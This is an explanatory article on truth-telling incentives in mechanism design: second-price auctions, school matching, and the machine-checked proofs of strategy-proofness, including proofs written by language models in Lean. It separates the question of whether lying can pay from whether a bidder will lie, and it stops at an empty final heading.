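# Verified truth-telling incentives and the actual behaviour of bidders

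## Second-price auctions and the two questions about truth-telling

Mechanism design is the part of economics and computer science that writes rules for people who have private information and their own interests. A seller does not know what a painting is worth to each buyer, and a school authority does not know which school each family prefers. Both have to ask, and the people they ask may benefit from lying. Since the 1990s, economists have written such rules for spectrum sales, the programme that places American medical graduates in their first jobs, public school admissions and swaps of donated goods between food banks (Li, 2024, *Designing Simple Mechanisms*).

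Some of these rules have a mathematical proof that no participant can gain by lying, and computer scientists have written a few of these proofs in a form that a program can check. The proofs cover the rules and the payoffs, but they do not establish whether a given bidder, human or software, will tell the truth. Researchers study that by observing what bidders do.

A mechanism, or protocol, is the set of rules that turns participants' reports or moves into an allocation (who gets what) and payments (who owes what). *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) formally defines it as the messages open to each participant and a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. The messages are bids in a sealed-bid auction and ranked lists in school admissions.

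A bidder's private value is what the item is worth to that bidder, who knows this amount and would not change it after learning what the other bidders know. Many real goods do not have private values. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) gives the example of an oil lease, where each company commissions its own geological survey and would change its estimate after seeing a rival's results. The examples below use only private values. The winner's payoff is their value minus the price, while a loser pays nothing and has a payoff of zero. A bid is truthful if it equals the bidder's private value, and a ranking is truthful if it matches the participant's real preferences. "Lying" means any other report, including an honest mistake.

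### The second-price auction, case by case

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Stamp sellers used the format as early as 1893, according to Li, but its theory starts with the economist William Vickrey's 1961 paper, *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*.

Suppose a bidder with a private value of 60 faces one rival and bids 60. If the rival has bid 50, she wins, pays 50 and gains 10. If the rival has bid 70, she loses and gains nothing.

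Suppose she overstates her value and bids 80, hoping to win more often. She beats the rival who bids 70, but pays 70 for something worth 60 to her, which leaves her 10 worse off than if she had lost. If she instead bids 40, hoping for a bargain, she loses to the rival who bids 50 and misses the gain of 10 that a truthful bid would have brought. Underbidding could not have lowered her price, because the price was set by the rival's bid of 50.

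| Her bid (value 60) | Payoff if the rival bids 50 | Payoff if the rival bids 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 80 | 10 | −10 |

In neither column does another bid beat 60. The same holds for any numbers and any number of rivals, and the argument is short. Only the highest of the rival bids matters; call it *p*, and call her value *v*. If she wins, her payoff is *v* − *p*. If she loses, it is 0. Her own bid appears in neither expression. All it does is settle which of the two she gets. She would like to win when *v* is above *p* and to lose when *v* is below *p*, and a bid of exactly *v* brings that about whatever *p* turns out to be. (When the two are equal, winning and losing are both worth zero.)

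Economists call a strategy dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the others do. This allows ties, and the table contains several. Against a rival bid of 50, for example, bidding 80 earns her the same 10 as bidding her true value of 60. So truth-telling can be dominant in this weak sense even though a lie does not always leave the bidder worse off. Bidding 61 instead of 60 loses her money only if the best rival bid falls between the two.

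A mechanism is strategy-proof if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for every participant. Written out, the condition is

payoff(truth, others' reports) ≥ payoff(lie, others' reports)

for every participant, every true value, every possible lie and every combination of the others' reports. Those four "everys" are what a formal proof has to cover, and what a proof-checking program confirms that it covers. The condition involves no probabilities. Nor does it require the rivals to be sensible, since it has to hold against foolish bids as well.

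### When the winner pays her own bid

In the more familiar sealed-bid format, the first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. A truthful bidder can never gain, because if she bids 60 and wins, she pays 60 for something worth 60 to her. To gain, she has to shade her bid, meaning bid below her value, and how far she should shade depends on her rival. If the rival bids 50, she can gain nearly 10 by bidding just over 50, but if the rival bids 20, she can gain nearly 40 by bidding just over 20. A lower bid reduces both the price she would pay and her chance of winning. Because the right balance depends on what others bid, the format has no dominant strategy, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out.

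Theorists usually predict bids in such a setting using the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Vickrey worked out a simple case for what amounts to the first-price auction. Each bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, independently of the others' values, and everybody knows this. In equilibrium, each of *N* bidders bids (*N* − 1)/*N* of her value, which is half with two bidders and four-fifths with five.

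In the two-bidder case, let values run from 0 to 100 and suppose the rival bids half his value. A bid of *b* (up to 50) beats him whenever his value is below 2*b*, which has probability 2*b*/100. The expected gain for our bidder, whose value is 60, is therefore (60 − *b*) × 2*b*/100. This is largest at *b* = 30, where it is 18; at 20 or 40 it is 16. So she bids half her value too, and neither bidder has a reason to change their bid.

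Truthful bidding by everyone is also a Nash equilibrium in a second-price auction, but a bidder there does not need equilibrium reasoning to choose her bid. In the first-price auction, 30 is her best bid only if her beliefs about her rival are correct.

An auction can also give a weaker guarantee, that honesty is a bidder's best policy on average if her rival is honest too. Suppose the auctioneer does the shading for the bidders. He asks both for their values, gives the item to the one with the higher report, and charges the winner half of what she reported. If our bidder reports *r* and her rival tells the truth, she wins with probability *r*/100 and her expected gain is (60 − *r*/2) × *r*/100. This is largest when she reports her true value of 60, and again comes to 18. Reports of 40 and 80 yield 16 each. Honesty is not a dominant strategy, though. If she knew that the rival had reported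 20, she could report 21, pay 10.50 and gain 49.50, instead of the 30 she would gain by telling the truth.

Mechanisms with this weaker property are called Bayesian incentive compatible. *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) defines the property with the same inequality as above, but with expected payoffs on both sides. These payoffs are averaged over any randomness in the mechanism and over the other participants' true types (here, their values), which are drawn independently from a known distribution. The guarantee depends on that distribution being accurate and assumes that the other participants are truthful.

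Letting the auctioneer shade bids on the bidders' behalf is an example of a general result called the revelation principle. Li explains that, under some conditions, theorists lose nothing by considering only mechanisms in which participants report their private information directly and do best by reporting it truthfully.

### What designers want the truth for

Vickrey began with a public agency that wants to correct a market with too few traders. The agency needs unbiased reports of sellers' costs and buyers' values, but the traders have a reason to understate supply and demand in the hope of moving the price. For a single item, the simpler aim is to give it to the person who values it most. A first-price auction can achieve this when the bidders are alike and all bid below their values by the same formula, because the person with the highest value still bids the most. If bidders differ,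 or some get the strategy wrong, the item may go to someone who values it less.

Vickrey also argued that second-price auctions take bidders less effort. A first-price bidder has to study the whole market, including what rivals think the item is worth and how they are likely to bid. A second-price bidder need only work out her own value, "at a considerable saving in mental strain", which Vickrey thought might attract more bidders. The seller need not lose money, because in the symmetrical case both formats bring the same average price, about 33 with two bidders and values between 0 and 100. Second-price bidders bid higher, but the winner pays the lower of the two bids.

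### Ranking schools

Many allocation procedures do not use prices. The standard example is deferred acceptance, which Gale and Shapley (2013) proposed for college places in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a reprint of their 1962 article. Every applicant applies to her first choice. Each college puts its best applicants on a waiting list, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and each college keeps the best of the new applicants and those already on its list, and rejects the others. When no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply, the colleges admit everyone on their lists. In practice, people submit rankings and a computer runs the rounds.

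Suppose three schools, North, South and East, have one place each. Ana and Ben both rank North first, South second and East third; Cal ranks South first, North second and East third. North prefers Ben to Ana and Ana to Cal. South prefers Ana to Cal and Cal to Ben. In the first round, North keeps Ben and rejects Ana, while South keeps Cal. Ana then applies to South, which prefers her and drops Cal. Cal applies to North, is rejected, and goes to East. Ana gets her second choice, and applying to North first did not hurt her chances at South, because South's acceptance of Cal was not final.

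If the schools had admitted students immediately, Cal would have filled South in the first round and Ana would have ended up at East. She would have done better to pretend that South was her favourite. Immediate acceptance gives her a reason to misreport, much as a first-price auction gives one to a bidder. Deferring acceptance removes that reason.

The result is also stable, meaning that no applicant and school would both prefer each other to what they got. Gale and Shapley proved that every applicant does at least as well under it as under any other stable assignment.

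Deferred acceptance with applicants proposing is strategy-proof only for the applicants. Roth (2007) explains in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* that stating true preferences is a dominant strategy for each applicant, but that no procedure that always yields a stable matching can make truth-telling dominant for everyone on both sides. A small example shows how a school can gain by misreporting. Ana prefers North and Ben prefers South, while North prefers Ben and South prefers Ana. With truthful reports, both applicants get their first choice. If North declares Ana unacceptable, she moves on to South, South drops Ben for her, and Ben goes to North, which preferred him. Versions of deferred acceptance place American doctors in their first jobs and assign pupils to schools in Boston and New York.

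### Two questions

Whether a participant can gain by lying under these rules is a different question from whether a particular participant will lie. People easily confuse the two in conversation, partly because a designer who says that a mechanism "makes people tell the truth" could mean that they can't gain by lying or that they won't lie.

The first question is about rules and payoffs. For the second-price auction, the argument with *v* and *p* answers it without anyone having to hold an auction. That argument describes the bidder only by her value and her possible bids, so her intelligence, experience and opinion of auctioneers are irrelevant. When people get the answer wrong, they are wrong about the rules. The American medical match once claimed that students could not gain by misreporting their preferences, when its algorithm had the hospitals proposing, and Google made a similar claim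 for its early advertising auctions. Li cites both claims as false, and probably honest mistakes. They would have been false even if every student and advertiser had reported truthfully.

The second question is about a particular agent, such as a medical student or a piece of bidding software. Answering it requires knowing how that agent chooses, including what it takes the rules to be and what it is trying to achieve. One person bids 80 in a second-price auction, more than the item is worth to her, because she thinks a high bid improves her chances at no cost, although misreporting can't help her there. Another bids her full value of 60 in a first-price auction, where a lower bid would benefit her, because anything less feels dishonest to her. Neither bidder is a counterexample to any theorem.

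For a long time theorists had little reason to separate the two questions. Li writes that early work treated a mechanism as a metaphor. In 1973 Leonid Hurwicz, one of the founders of the field, described it as a console of dials in front of each person, representing all the haggling and shopping that people do anyway. Because nobody had to use an actual console, it hardly mattered whether people understood it. Their understanding mattered a good deal once economists began to write rules that real bidders and students have to follow.

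"Incentive compatible" normally refers to the first question. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) adds the word "behavioral" to refer to the second, and asks how an experimenter could test whether a mechanism that is incentive compatible on paper is also incentive compatible in practice. Barthe and colleagues, who work on formal proofs, say that one can verify an algorithm in isolation, whereas the success of a mechanism also depends on a realistic model of the people who use it.

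## How a machine checks that lying never pays

A person can follow the argument with *v* and *p* in a minute. A computer can check it only after somebody has written out the claim, and every step of its proof, in a fixed notation. The claim here is the inequality that defines strategy-proofness. If *u*(*v*; *b*, *r*) is the payoff of a bidder with value *v* who bids *b* against the list of rival bids *r*, it reads

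*u*(*v*; *v*, *r*) ≥ *u*(*v*; *b*, *r*)

for every bidder, every *v*, every *b* and every *r*. The *v* before the semicolon is the same on both sides, because a lie changes the bid but not what the item is worth to the bidder.

A proof is formal if every step applies one of a fixed set of rules, leaving no gaps for the reader to fill. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows those rules. Textbook proofs are much less strict. In *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2018) started from a proof for the second-price auction by the economist Eric Maskin. Maskin asserts that underbidding changes the outcome in only one circumstance and covers overbidding with the words "by symmetric argument". They rewrote the proof as four cases. As before, *p* is the highest rival bid. Each cell gives the payoff from bidding truthfully first and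 the payoff from some other bid second.

| | The other bid wins | The other bid loses |
|---|---|---|
| Truth wins, so *v* ≥ *p* | *v* − *p* and *v* − *p*: equal | *v* − *p* and 0: truth at least as good |
| Truth loses, so *v* ≤ *p* | 0 and *v* − *p*: truth at least as good | 0 and 0: equal |

A bid either wins or loses, so there is no fifth case, and a tie between *v* and *p* fits either row.

Kerber and colleagues then wrote the proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant. The user of such a program builds a formal proof piece by piece, while the software fills in routine steps and checks the whole. Their main file has 185 lines, or 404 with the supporting files. By a measure that ignores layout, the code was only 1.1 times the size of their four-case proof on paper, which was unusually detailed. A factor of about four is more typical.

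Checking proofs this strictly has exposed gaps in them. The computer scientist Tobias Nipkow tried to formalise a proof of Arrow's theorem on voting from a working paper by John Geanakoplos, but got stuck because the central lemma was missing two pieces of argument. Geanakoplos dealt with both in the published version.

### Two runs of one program

Watching a single auction cannot reveal whether the truth was a bidder's best choice. If she bid 60 and gained 10, we still need to know what she would have gained with some other bid. Strategy-proofness is therefore a statement about two runs of the same auction, and computer scientists call such statements relational properties. Barthe and colleagues built their method on this observation. They write a program that computes one bidder's payoff from her true value and her report, consider two copies of it side by side, and attach three conditions:

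- The true value is the same in both runs.
- In the first run, the report equals the true value.
- The payoff in the first run is at least the payoff in the second.

The first two are premises, and the third is what the tool has to prove. The report in the second run can be anything, so the proof covers every possible lie. A dominant-strategy claim adds the premise that the rivals' bids are the same in both runs.

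The tool analyses the text of the program, leaving the values and bids as symbols rather than trying out particular numbers. A finite proof can therefore cover infinitely many cases.

The payoff program takes the true value as an input, although no auctioneer knows it. The program uses this value only to calculate the payoff, not to allocate the item or set the price.

Barthe and colleagues wrote their programs in HOARe², a language they had designed for relational properties, and verified mechanisms including the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG. VCG extends the second-price auction to any choice among outcomes. It picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the amount by which her presence reduces the total for everybody else. With a single item, the others would get the second-highest value if the winner stayed away and get nothing when she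 takes part, so she pays the second-highest bid. Once they had annotated a few helper functions, such as the one that finds the best outcome, the tool proved truthfulness automatically.

### A mechanism too complicated to see through

Their main test was much harder. The replica-surrogate-matching mechanism, which Jason Hartline, Robert Kleinberg and Azarakhsh Malekian published in 2011, turns any algorithm that chooses outcomes from people's reports into a Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism. Hardly anybody could tell by looking at it that truthful reporting is the best strategy, and the original proof was a research result in its own right.

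The mechanism never gives a participant's report directly to the algorithm. It first exchanges the report for a substitute, in a small imaginary market:

1. It draws several types (a type is a participant's private information, such as her value) from the known distribution and slips the participant's reported type in among them at a random position. These are the replicas, and they act as buyers.
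2. It draws an equal number of further types from the same distribution. These are the surrogates, and they act as goods.
3. It works out what each surrogate is worth to each replica. This is the value that a person of the replica's type could expect if the algorithm received the surrogate as her report and everybody else's type came from the known distribution.
4. It runs VCG on this market, so that every replica gets one surrogate and a price.
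5. The participant pays the price for her slot, and the algorithm receives her surrogate in place of her report.

Every participant goes through the same procedure separately, and the algorithm then runs on the surrogates.

Honesty is the best strategy in the imaginary market because VCG is truthful. It is also best in the real market only if step 3 values the surrogates correctly. Step 3 assumes that the algorithm's other inputs, which are the other participants' surrogates, follow the known distribution. The proof therefore needs a lemma showing that if a type drawn from the distribution goes into the procedure, the surrogate that comes out follows the same distribution.

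To verify all this, Barthe and colleagues began by writing the expected payoff of one participant as a program, with everybody else reporting truthfully. They left the algorithm, the set of types and the valuation function unspecified, so that one proof covers every mechanism anyone might build in this way. (They worked with an idealised version, in which the mechanism computes exact expected values.)

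Next they annotated the program with the incentive property and some intermediate facts: that VCG is truthful, that it assigns each surrogate exactly once, and that the procedure preserves the distribution. They also included the fact that if one payoff is at least as high as another for every outcome of the random draws, it is at least as high on average. The tool takes this last fact and others about basic operations as axioms, and has to prove the rest.

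The tool generated a set of logical formulas from the annotated program. These formulas, called verification conditions, together imply the incentive property. The tool passed them to solvers that search for proofs automatically. The solvers proved all but three before running out of time.

The researchers proved two of the remaining three by hand in Coq, a general-purpose proof assistant, and call them uninteresting. They proved the third, the lemma about the distribution, in EasyCrypt, a tool with which a person shows that two programs are equivalent by rewriting one step by step until it matches the other. The rewriting is easiest to follow with only two replicas and two surrogates. The first program draws a participant's type and puts it through the whole procedure. A coin flip decides whether her type goes into the first or the second slot, and after VCG has run, the program reads off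 the surrogate from that slot. Both replicas are independent draws from the same distribution, so their order doesn't matter, and the coin flip can move to after the VCG step. At that point VCG has assigned one surrogate to each slot, so the flip picks one of two independent draws. That is equivalent to making a single draw from the distribution, which is what the lemma claims.

Those last few proofs took the most time. Barthe and colleagues conclude that how hard a mechanism is to verify depends more on the complexity of its proof than on that of the mechanism, and that clean proofs whose steps each concern a small part of the program are the easiest to handle.

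Proving that bidders can never gain by lying may take original research, and for some classes of mechanism there may be no algorithm that can always determine whether this is true. But somebody has to build the proof only once per mechanism. Checking it is automatic and takes polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the proof's size.

### Publishing the proof with the auction

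If checking a proof takes little computation, a seller can do the harder work of constructing it and let everyone else check the result. Bai, Tadjouddine and colleagues worked out such a scheme for software that bids on people's behalf in online auctions, in *A Proof-Carrying Code Approach to Certificate Auction Mechanisms*. They took the idea from computer security, where the supplier of a program can attach a proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient's machine checks the proof before installing the program. In their version, the auctioneer publishes the auction rules with a certificate, which is a Coq proof that, say, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. A bidding program downloads both and runs a small standalone checker before deciding whether to take part and how to bid.

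A certificate holds only for the auction rules it was written for. Suppose a first-price auction house, where truthful bidders never gain, offers visitors the proof for the second-price auction. Bai and colleagues explain that the checker would find a mismatch between the proof and the auction's specification, which would show the bidding program that the recommendation was wrong.

Their proof for the second-price auction has six cases, three for overbidding and three for underbidding, depending on where the bid to beat falls. They assume whole-number bids and no ties. They also wrote a certificate for the English auction, in which the price rises as bidders outbid one another, and proved that a bidder does best by bidding up to their value and no further.

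The second-price proof by Bai and colleagues uses a definition that does not quite fit the auction. It calculates payoffs from the second-highest bid in the whole list, which is the highest rival bid for the winner, as it should be, but not for a loser. For example, if a bidder with a value of 60 bids 40 against rivals who bid 90 and 50, the second-highest bid is 50. The formula then gives her a payoff of 10 for telling the truth, although a bid of 60 would still have lost to the 90. If the variable stands for the highest rival bid instead, all six comparisons are correct and the theorem is the familiar one. A proof checker cannot detect this kind of error, because every step follows from the definition in the file.

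The scheme also has practical weaknesses. As Bai and colleagues describe it, the bidding program gets the checker from the auctioneer, and a dishonest auctioneer could supply one that approves everything. A careful buyer would get the checker from somewhere else. A second weakness, which they acknowledge, is that a bidding program can interpret an auction only if it already has that auction's specification. A program that has only the specification for the English auction will ignore auction houses that run any other kind.

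Even a sound certificate for the right rules covers only the specification, and the auctioneer's software may depart from it. Isabelle can narrow this gap by generating a working program from a specification. Kerber and colleagues describe how they and Marco Caminati did this for a version of the Vickrey auction that sells several items at once. They wrote one specification close to the usual definition on paper and another as an algorithm, proved the two equivalent, and had Isabelle generate the code from the second. They also proved that the auction sells only the goods available, never charges a negative price and gives exactly one result for any set of bids. Barthe and colleagues point out that this work did not cover incentives.

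### Searching instead of proving

All these methods need a person who can write, or at least guide, a proof, but in principle model checking does not. A model checker is a program that goes through every state a system can reach and tests whether a property holds in each. Engineers use model checkers to check chip designs.

For an auction, this means trying every combination of true value, report and rival bids, and the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. With three bidders and whole-number bids from 0 to 100, checking one bidder's incentives requires trying about 104 million combinations. With ten bidders, it requires more than 10²².

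Kerber and colleagues summarise how Emmanuel Tadjouddine, Frank Guerin and Wamberto Vasconcelos got round this for the second-price auction. They removed the variables that did not affect strategy-proofness, then replaced the numerical bids with three possibilities: above the bidder's valuation, equal to it, or below it. After both simplifications, a standard model checker called SPIN verified strategy-proofness for any number of bidders in a quarter of a second. But somebody first had to prove by hand that the three-way simplification was sound, meaning that whatever holds for the simplified auction also holds for the real one. Barthe and colleagues add that these automatic approaches do not extend to Bayesian incentive compatibility.

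Another way to avoid proofs is to allow only mechanisms of a form that a computer can always check. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (Brânzei and Procaccia, 2014) does this for a problem without payments. Several people live along a street, each reports her position, and the mechanism decides where to build a facility that everybody wants close by. Suppose three people live at 0, 15 and 30. If the mechanism builds at the average of the reports, the truth puts the facility at 15, but the person at 30 can move it to her own position by reporting 75. The median is also 15, but she cannot pull it towards her, because it changes only if she reports a position below 15, and then it moves away from her.

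Brânzei and Procaccia require that the mechanism be a decision tree. Each branching point compares two reported positions, and each leaf, or end point, places the facility at a weighted average of the reports. For each person and each pair of leaves, their algorithm looks for two lists of reports that differ only in that person's entry, where the honest list leads to the first leaf, the other leads to the second, and the second leaf places the facility closer to her. Comparisons and weighted averages are linear, so each search is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. Any search that succeeds finds a profitable lie, and if all of them fail, the mechanism is truthful for every possible set of positions on the line, without rounding to whole numbers.

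A linear program cannot express "strictly closer", so the algorithm requires an improvement of at least 1. This misses no cases, because multiplying all the positions by a large enough number raises any improvement, however small, to at least 1.

Checking takes polynomial time in the number of people and the size of the tree, but limiting the tree's size can make the outcome worse. Without a size limit, a truthful mechanism can minimise the total distance that people have to travel. With a deterministic tree of polynomial size, the total in the worst case exceeds the minimum by a factor that grows roughly as *n*/log *n*, where *n* is the number of people. If the tree is drawn at random, the mechanism can come as close to the minimum as the designer likes and remain truthful whichever tree is drawn.

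### Judging an auction by its results

Sometimes the rules are not available, as when an online marketplace keeps its code secret. Brânzei and Procaccia describe a method that Laura Kang and David Parkes proposed for such cases, called passive verification. An intermediary records the bids a mechanism receives and the outcomes it produces, and checks whether they contradict strategy-proofness.

Records from two auctions can be enough to show that a mechanism is not strategy-proof. Suppose that in one auction the bids are 60 and 50 and the winner pays 60, and in another the bids are 51 and 50 and the winner pays 51. A bidder with a value of 60 could then have gained 9 by bidding 51 in the first auction. Confirming that a mechanism is strategy-proof takes far longer, because the intermediary must see every possible input to be certain of catching a violation. Until then, it may have found no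 violation only because the bids that would reveal one have not come up.

When a bidder's private information is a single number, a checker can examine the allocation rule alone, because suitable payments can make truth-telling a dominant strategy if the rule is monotone. For a single item, monotone means that raising a winning bid never makes it lose. Andrei Lapets, Alex Levin and David Parkes designed a programming language that checks monotonicity automatically, and demonstrated it on two simple auctions. Ahuva Mu'alem showed how to test a related property by sampling. Her test uses the allocation rule as a black box and assumes that all values are equally likely, but it shows only that truth-telling is dominant with high probability. Barthe and colleagues discuss both methods. Their own method required the full code of the mechanism but could prove exact truthfulness.

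### A verified auction that is not truthful

An auction can be called "formally verified" even if nobody has checked the bidders' incentives. In a diffusion auction, sellers pay buyers to invite their friends, because buyers would otherwise keep the auction to themselves to avoid competition. *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and Perrussel, 2025) introduces a logical language for making statements about such auctions, for example that a seller will be better off after paying a certain buyer to invite her friends. A program can check whether such a statement is true for a given network, with everyone's friendships, budgets and valuations specified.

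A machine can check a statement about particular invitations in polynomial time, provided that the auction's allocation and payments are quick to compute. This includes the claim that a given set of invitations is a Nash equilibrium among the sellers. In one example, two sellers each pay a buyer to bring in friends, and both end up better off. But this pair of invitations is not an equilibrium, because the first seller would do better still by paying a different buyer, whose friends include the highest bidder in the network.

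The language also has a strategic version, for claims about what a group of sellers can achieve no matter what the other sellers do. The program must then check each of the group's options against every possible reply from the others. This makes the problem PSPACE-complete, so a moderate amount of memory is enough, but every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

Galimullin and colleagues treat the sellers as the players and take the buyers' valuations as given, so their analysis does not cover misreporting by buyers. In the auction they use for their examples, the winner pays her full valuation, which would give a real buyer an incentive to understate it.

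### Proofs written by language models

Since 2026, language models have become good enough at writing formal proofs to do much of the work. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of formal proofs for economics and computation in Lean, another proof assistant. Garg has written no Lean code himself. A language model reads a research paper, translates its definitions and theorems into Lean, and writes the proofs, which Lean then checks.

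By July 2026 the library held 20 fully formalised papers and 4 partly formalised ones, almost a million lines in all. Fourteen of the twenty are Garg's own, and the other six include Gale and Shapley's article on college admissions. The shared part of the library includes definitions of dominant-strategy truthfulness and of mechanisms like VCG. Formalising one paper uses about a week's allowance of a subscription that costs $200 a month. At list price, the computing for the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost about $16,000.

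A long proof by an error-prone model can be trusted if Lean accepts it, because Lean has checked every line. But errors can still enter when the paper is translated into Lean, which checks that the formal theorem follows from the formal definitions but does not check that they match the paper's intended meaning. Garg finds that most errors occur in this translation. For instance, a model may add to a theorem's assumptions something that the paper proves. People make translation errors too, as the payoff formula in the Coq certificate above shows.

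Garg's workflow therefore collects the definitions and main theorems of each paper in one short file, the only part that a person has to compare with the original. One language model translates this file back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the paper's wording. Both could miss the same errors as the model that wrote the Lean code. People have so far checked only a few of the translations, and Garg admits that he cannot always tell whether a Lean definition is right. Another group has independently built a library with the same name in which human experts write the main definitions and statements, which is slower but leaves less to take on trust.

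Garg reports that the exercise has also revealed several unstated assumptions in the papers, but no fatal errors so far. Some published proofs were wrong, Garg says, but the theorems were true and the model found new proofs for them.

The methods differ in what they need to start from, and this largely determines how far a positive result reaches.

| Method | Starting point | Reach of a positive result | Main cost |
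|---|---|---|---|
| Two-run proof in HOARe² | Annotated payoff program | All types and reports; for the replica mechanism, also all algorithms and distributions | Manual proofs where solvers fail |
| Coq certificate | Rules and a finished proof | The specified auction, with whole-number bids and no ties | The auctioneer's one-off work |
| Model checking | Finite model of the auction | The model; the real auction if the simplification is sound | Number of combinations, or a proof of soundness |
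| Linear programming | Decision tree | All positions on a line | Worse outcomes from small trees |
| Passive checking | Past bids and outcomes | The inputs seen so far | Waiting for every possible input |
| Logic of diffusion auctions | Network with known valuations | Sellers' strategies in that network | Exponential time for strategic claims |
| Lean with a language model | Research paper | The Lean version of its theorems | Computing, and human checks of the translation |

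### What the theorem contains

Economists and computer scientists also use "verification" for checks on what participants report. In a "mechanism with verification", the designer can catch some lies. Brânzei and Procaccia trace the idea to Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen, who studied how to assign jobs to machines whose owners report how fast they are. Once a machine has done its job, the designer knows how long it took, so the payment can depend on both the report and the actual time. In some later versions, a participant can lie in only one direction, for instance by claiming to be slower than she is but not faster. In others, the designer detects a lie with some probability. All of these give the designer evidence about the participants, whereas the methods above give a verifier evidence about the rules. In a sealed-bid auction with private values, nobody ever finds out whether a bid was true.

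The Isabelle theorem of Kerber and colleagues is short enough to list everything in it:

- a set of at least two participants
- a value for each of them, which may not be negative
- an arbitrary list of bids
- the auction, as a relation between the bids that go in and the allocation and payments that come out
- a formula for the payoff, given a value, an allocation and a payment
- the inequality, which compares the payoff from the arbitrary list with the payoff after one participant's bid has changed to her value.

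The list includes no rule for how a participant decides what to bid. One line of the file defines truthful bids as equal to values. The alternative bid is a variable that ranges over all permissible bids, and nobody in the theorem chooses it. If every bidder at a real auction bid at random, the theorem would still be true and its proof would still pass the checker.

The Bayesian theorem for the replica-surrogate-matching mechanism also contains the distribution of types and a description of what the other participants report. Barthe and colleagues wrote that description into the payoff program themselves, and in it every other participant reports her true type. The tool analyses the description as part of the program and cannot check whether it fits any actual group of people.

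## From "cannot gain by lying" to "will tell the truth"

Since the theorem has no rule for choosing a bid, nobody can derive a forecast from it alone. Getting from the inequality to a truthful bid takes further premises, most of them about the bidder. For one bidder in a second-price auction, the whole argument is:

1. Under the rules, a truthful bid does at least as well as any other, whatever the rivals do.
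2. The bidder's real payoffs and options are the ones in the model.
3. She wants the highest payoff she can get.
4. She knows, or at least believes, that a truthful bid will get it for her.
5. If another bid would do just as well, she still chooses the truthful one.
6. She submits the bid she meant to submit.

Therefore she bids her value.

A verifier confirms only that a bidder cannot gain by lying under the payoff formula and permitted bids in the file it checks. It cannot check whether these fit the actual bidder. If she is colluding with a rival, for instance, she may gain by lying even though the proof is correct.

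The six lines together are enough for a truthful bid, but they aren't necessary. A bidder who thinks all lies are wrong will bid her value even if she has never wondered which bid pays best.

Suppose three people bid for the same painting. The first bids truthfully. The second always bids a tenth less than an item is worth to him, a habit from years of first-price auctions. The third picks a number at random.

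| Bidder | Value | Bid | Payoff | Payoff had this bidder alone bid truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Shades by a tenth | 70 | 63 | 0 | 5 |
| Random | 50 | 65 | −13 | 0 |

The random bidder wins and pays 63, so the painting goes to the person who values it least. In every row the last figure is at least as high as the one before it, so the inequality holds. The theorem is true of all three bidders, but a seller who used it to predict truthful bids would have been wrong about two of them.

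Some bidders want something other than value minus price, the payoff in the theorem. A bidder may enjoy making a rival pay more, and a company may reward its bidding software for the number of items it wins. Either the model has the wrong payoffs for these bidders, or it has the right ones and the bidders are not pursuing them. Both descriptions imply that the theorem's inequality holds for a quantity these bidders are not trying to maximise.

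### What a small lie costs

Even a bidder who cares about her payoff may not mind losing one per cent of it. How far she might then stray from the truth depends on how much a lie reduces her payoff. The inequality doesn't specify this, because it only rules out a gain.

Take one truthful rival whose value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Our bidder has value *v* and bids *b*, which is lower. The lie changes the result only if the rival's bid *p* falls between *b* and *v*. In that case the truth would have won her *v* − *p*, and the lower bid wins her nothing. Her expected loss is the sum of these missed gains:

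∫ (*v* − *p*) d*p*, from *b* to *v*, = (*v* − *b*)²/2

The formula is the same if she bids above her value. She then also wins when the rival's bid is between *v* and *b*, and overpays by the rival's bid minus *v*.

If her value is 0.8, a truthful bid earns her 0.8²/2 = 0.32 on average. If she bids 0.7 instead, she loses 0.1²/2 = 0.005, or about 1.6% of that. In nine auctions out of ten, the two bids bring exactly the same result, and in the tenth she misses a gain of 0.05 on average, so she would need a long run of auctions to notice the loss. Doubling the lie quadruples the loss, because a bigger lie changes the result more often and costs her more when it does. A bid of 0.6 therefore costs her 0.02, a little over 6%.

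Solving the formula for the bid shows that a bidder with a value of 0.8 can bid anything from about 0.69 to 0.91 and still get at least 98% of the best available payoff. Her bid therefore reveals her value only roughly, even though she nearly maximises her payoff.

The same error costs a bidder more in a first-price auction, where the rule for bidding well is also harder to follow. The first-price bidder with a value of 60 had a best bid of 30 and an expected gain of 18, and she lost 2 of that gain by bidding 10 too much or too little. Her best bid in the second-price auction also gives her an expected gain of 18, but an error of 10 costs her only 0.5. The first-price error costs more because her own bid sets the price she pays, so the error affects her whenever she wins.

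Underbidding costs a bidder more when she has more rivals. If our bidder with a value of 0.8 faces four truthful rivals instead of one, a truthful bid earns her only about 0.066 on average, because she wins less often and pays more when she does. Bidding 0.7 instead would reduce that by about 0.008, or 12%.

The same arithmetic applies when a bidder submits a different bid from the one she intended. If she aims at her value but her bids scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.05, she loses 0.05²/2 on average against a single rival, less than half a per cent of 0.32. Even a misplaced decimal point that turns 0.8 into 8 costs her only 0.02 on average, because the rival never bids more than 1, though it could ruin her if the rival made the same mistake.

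### An equilibrium of lies

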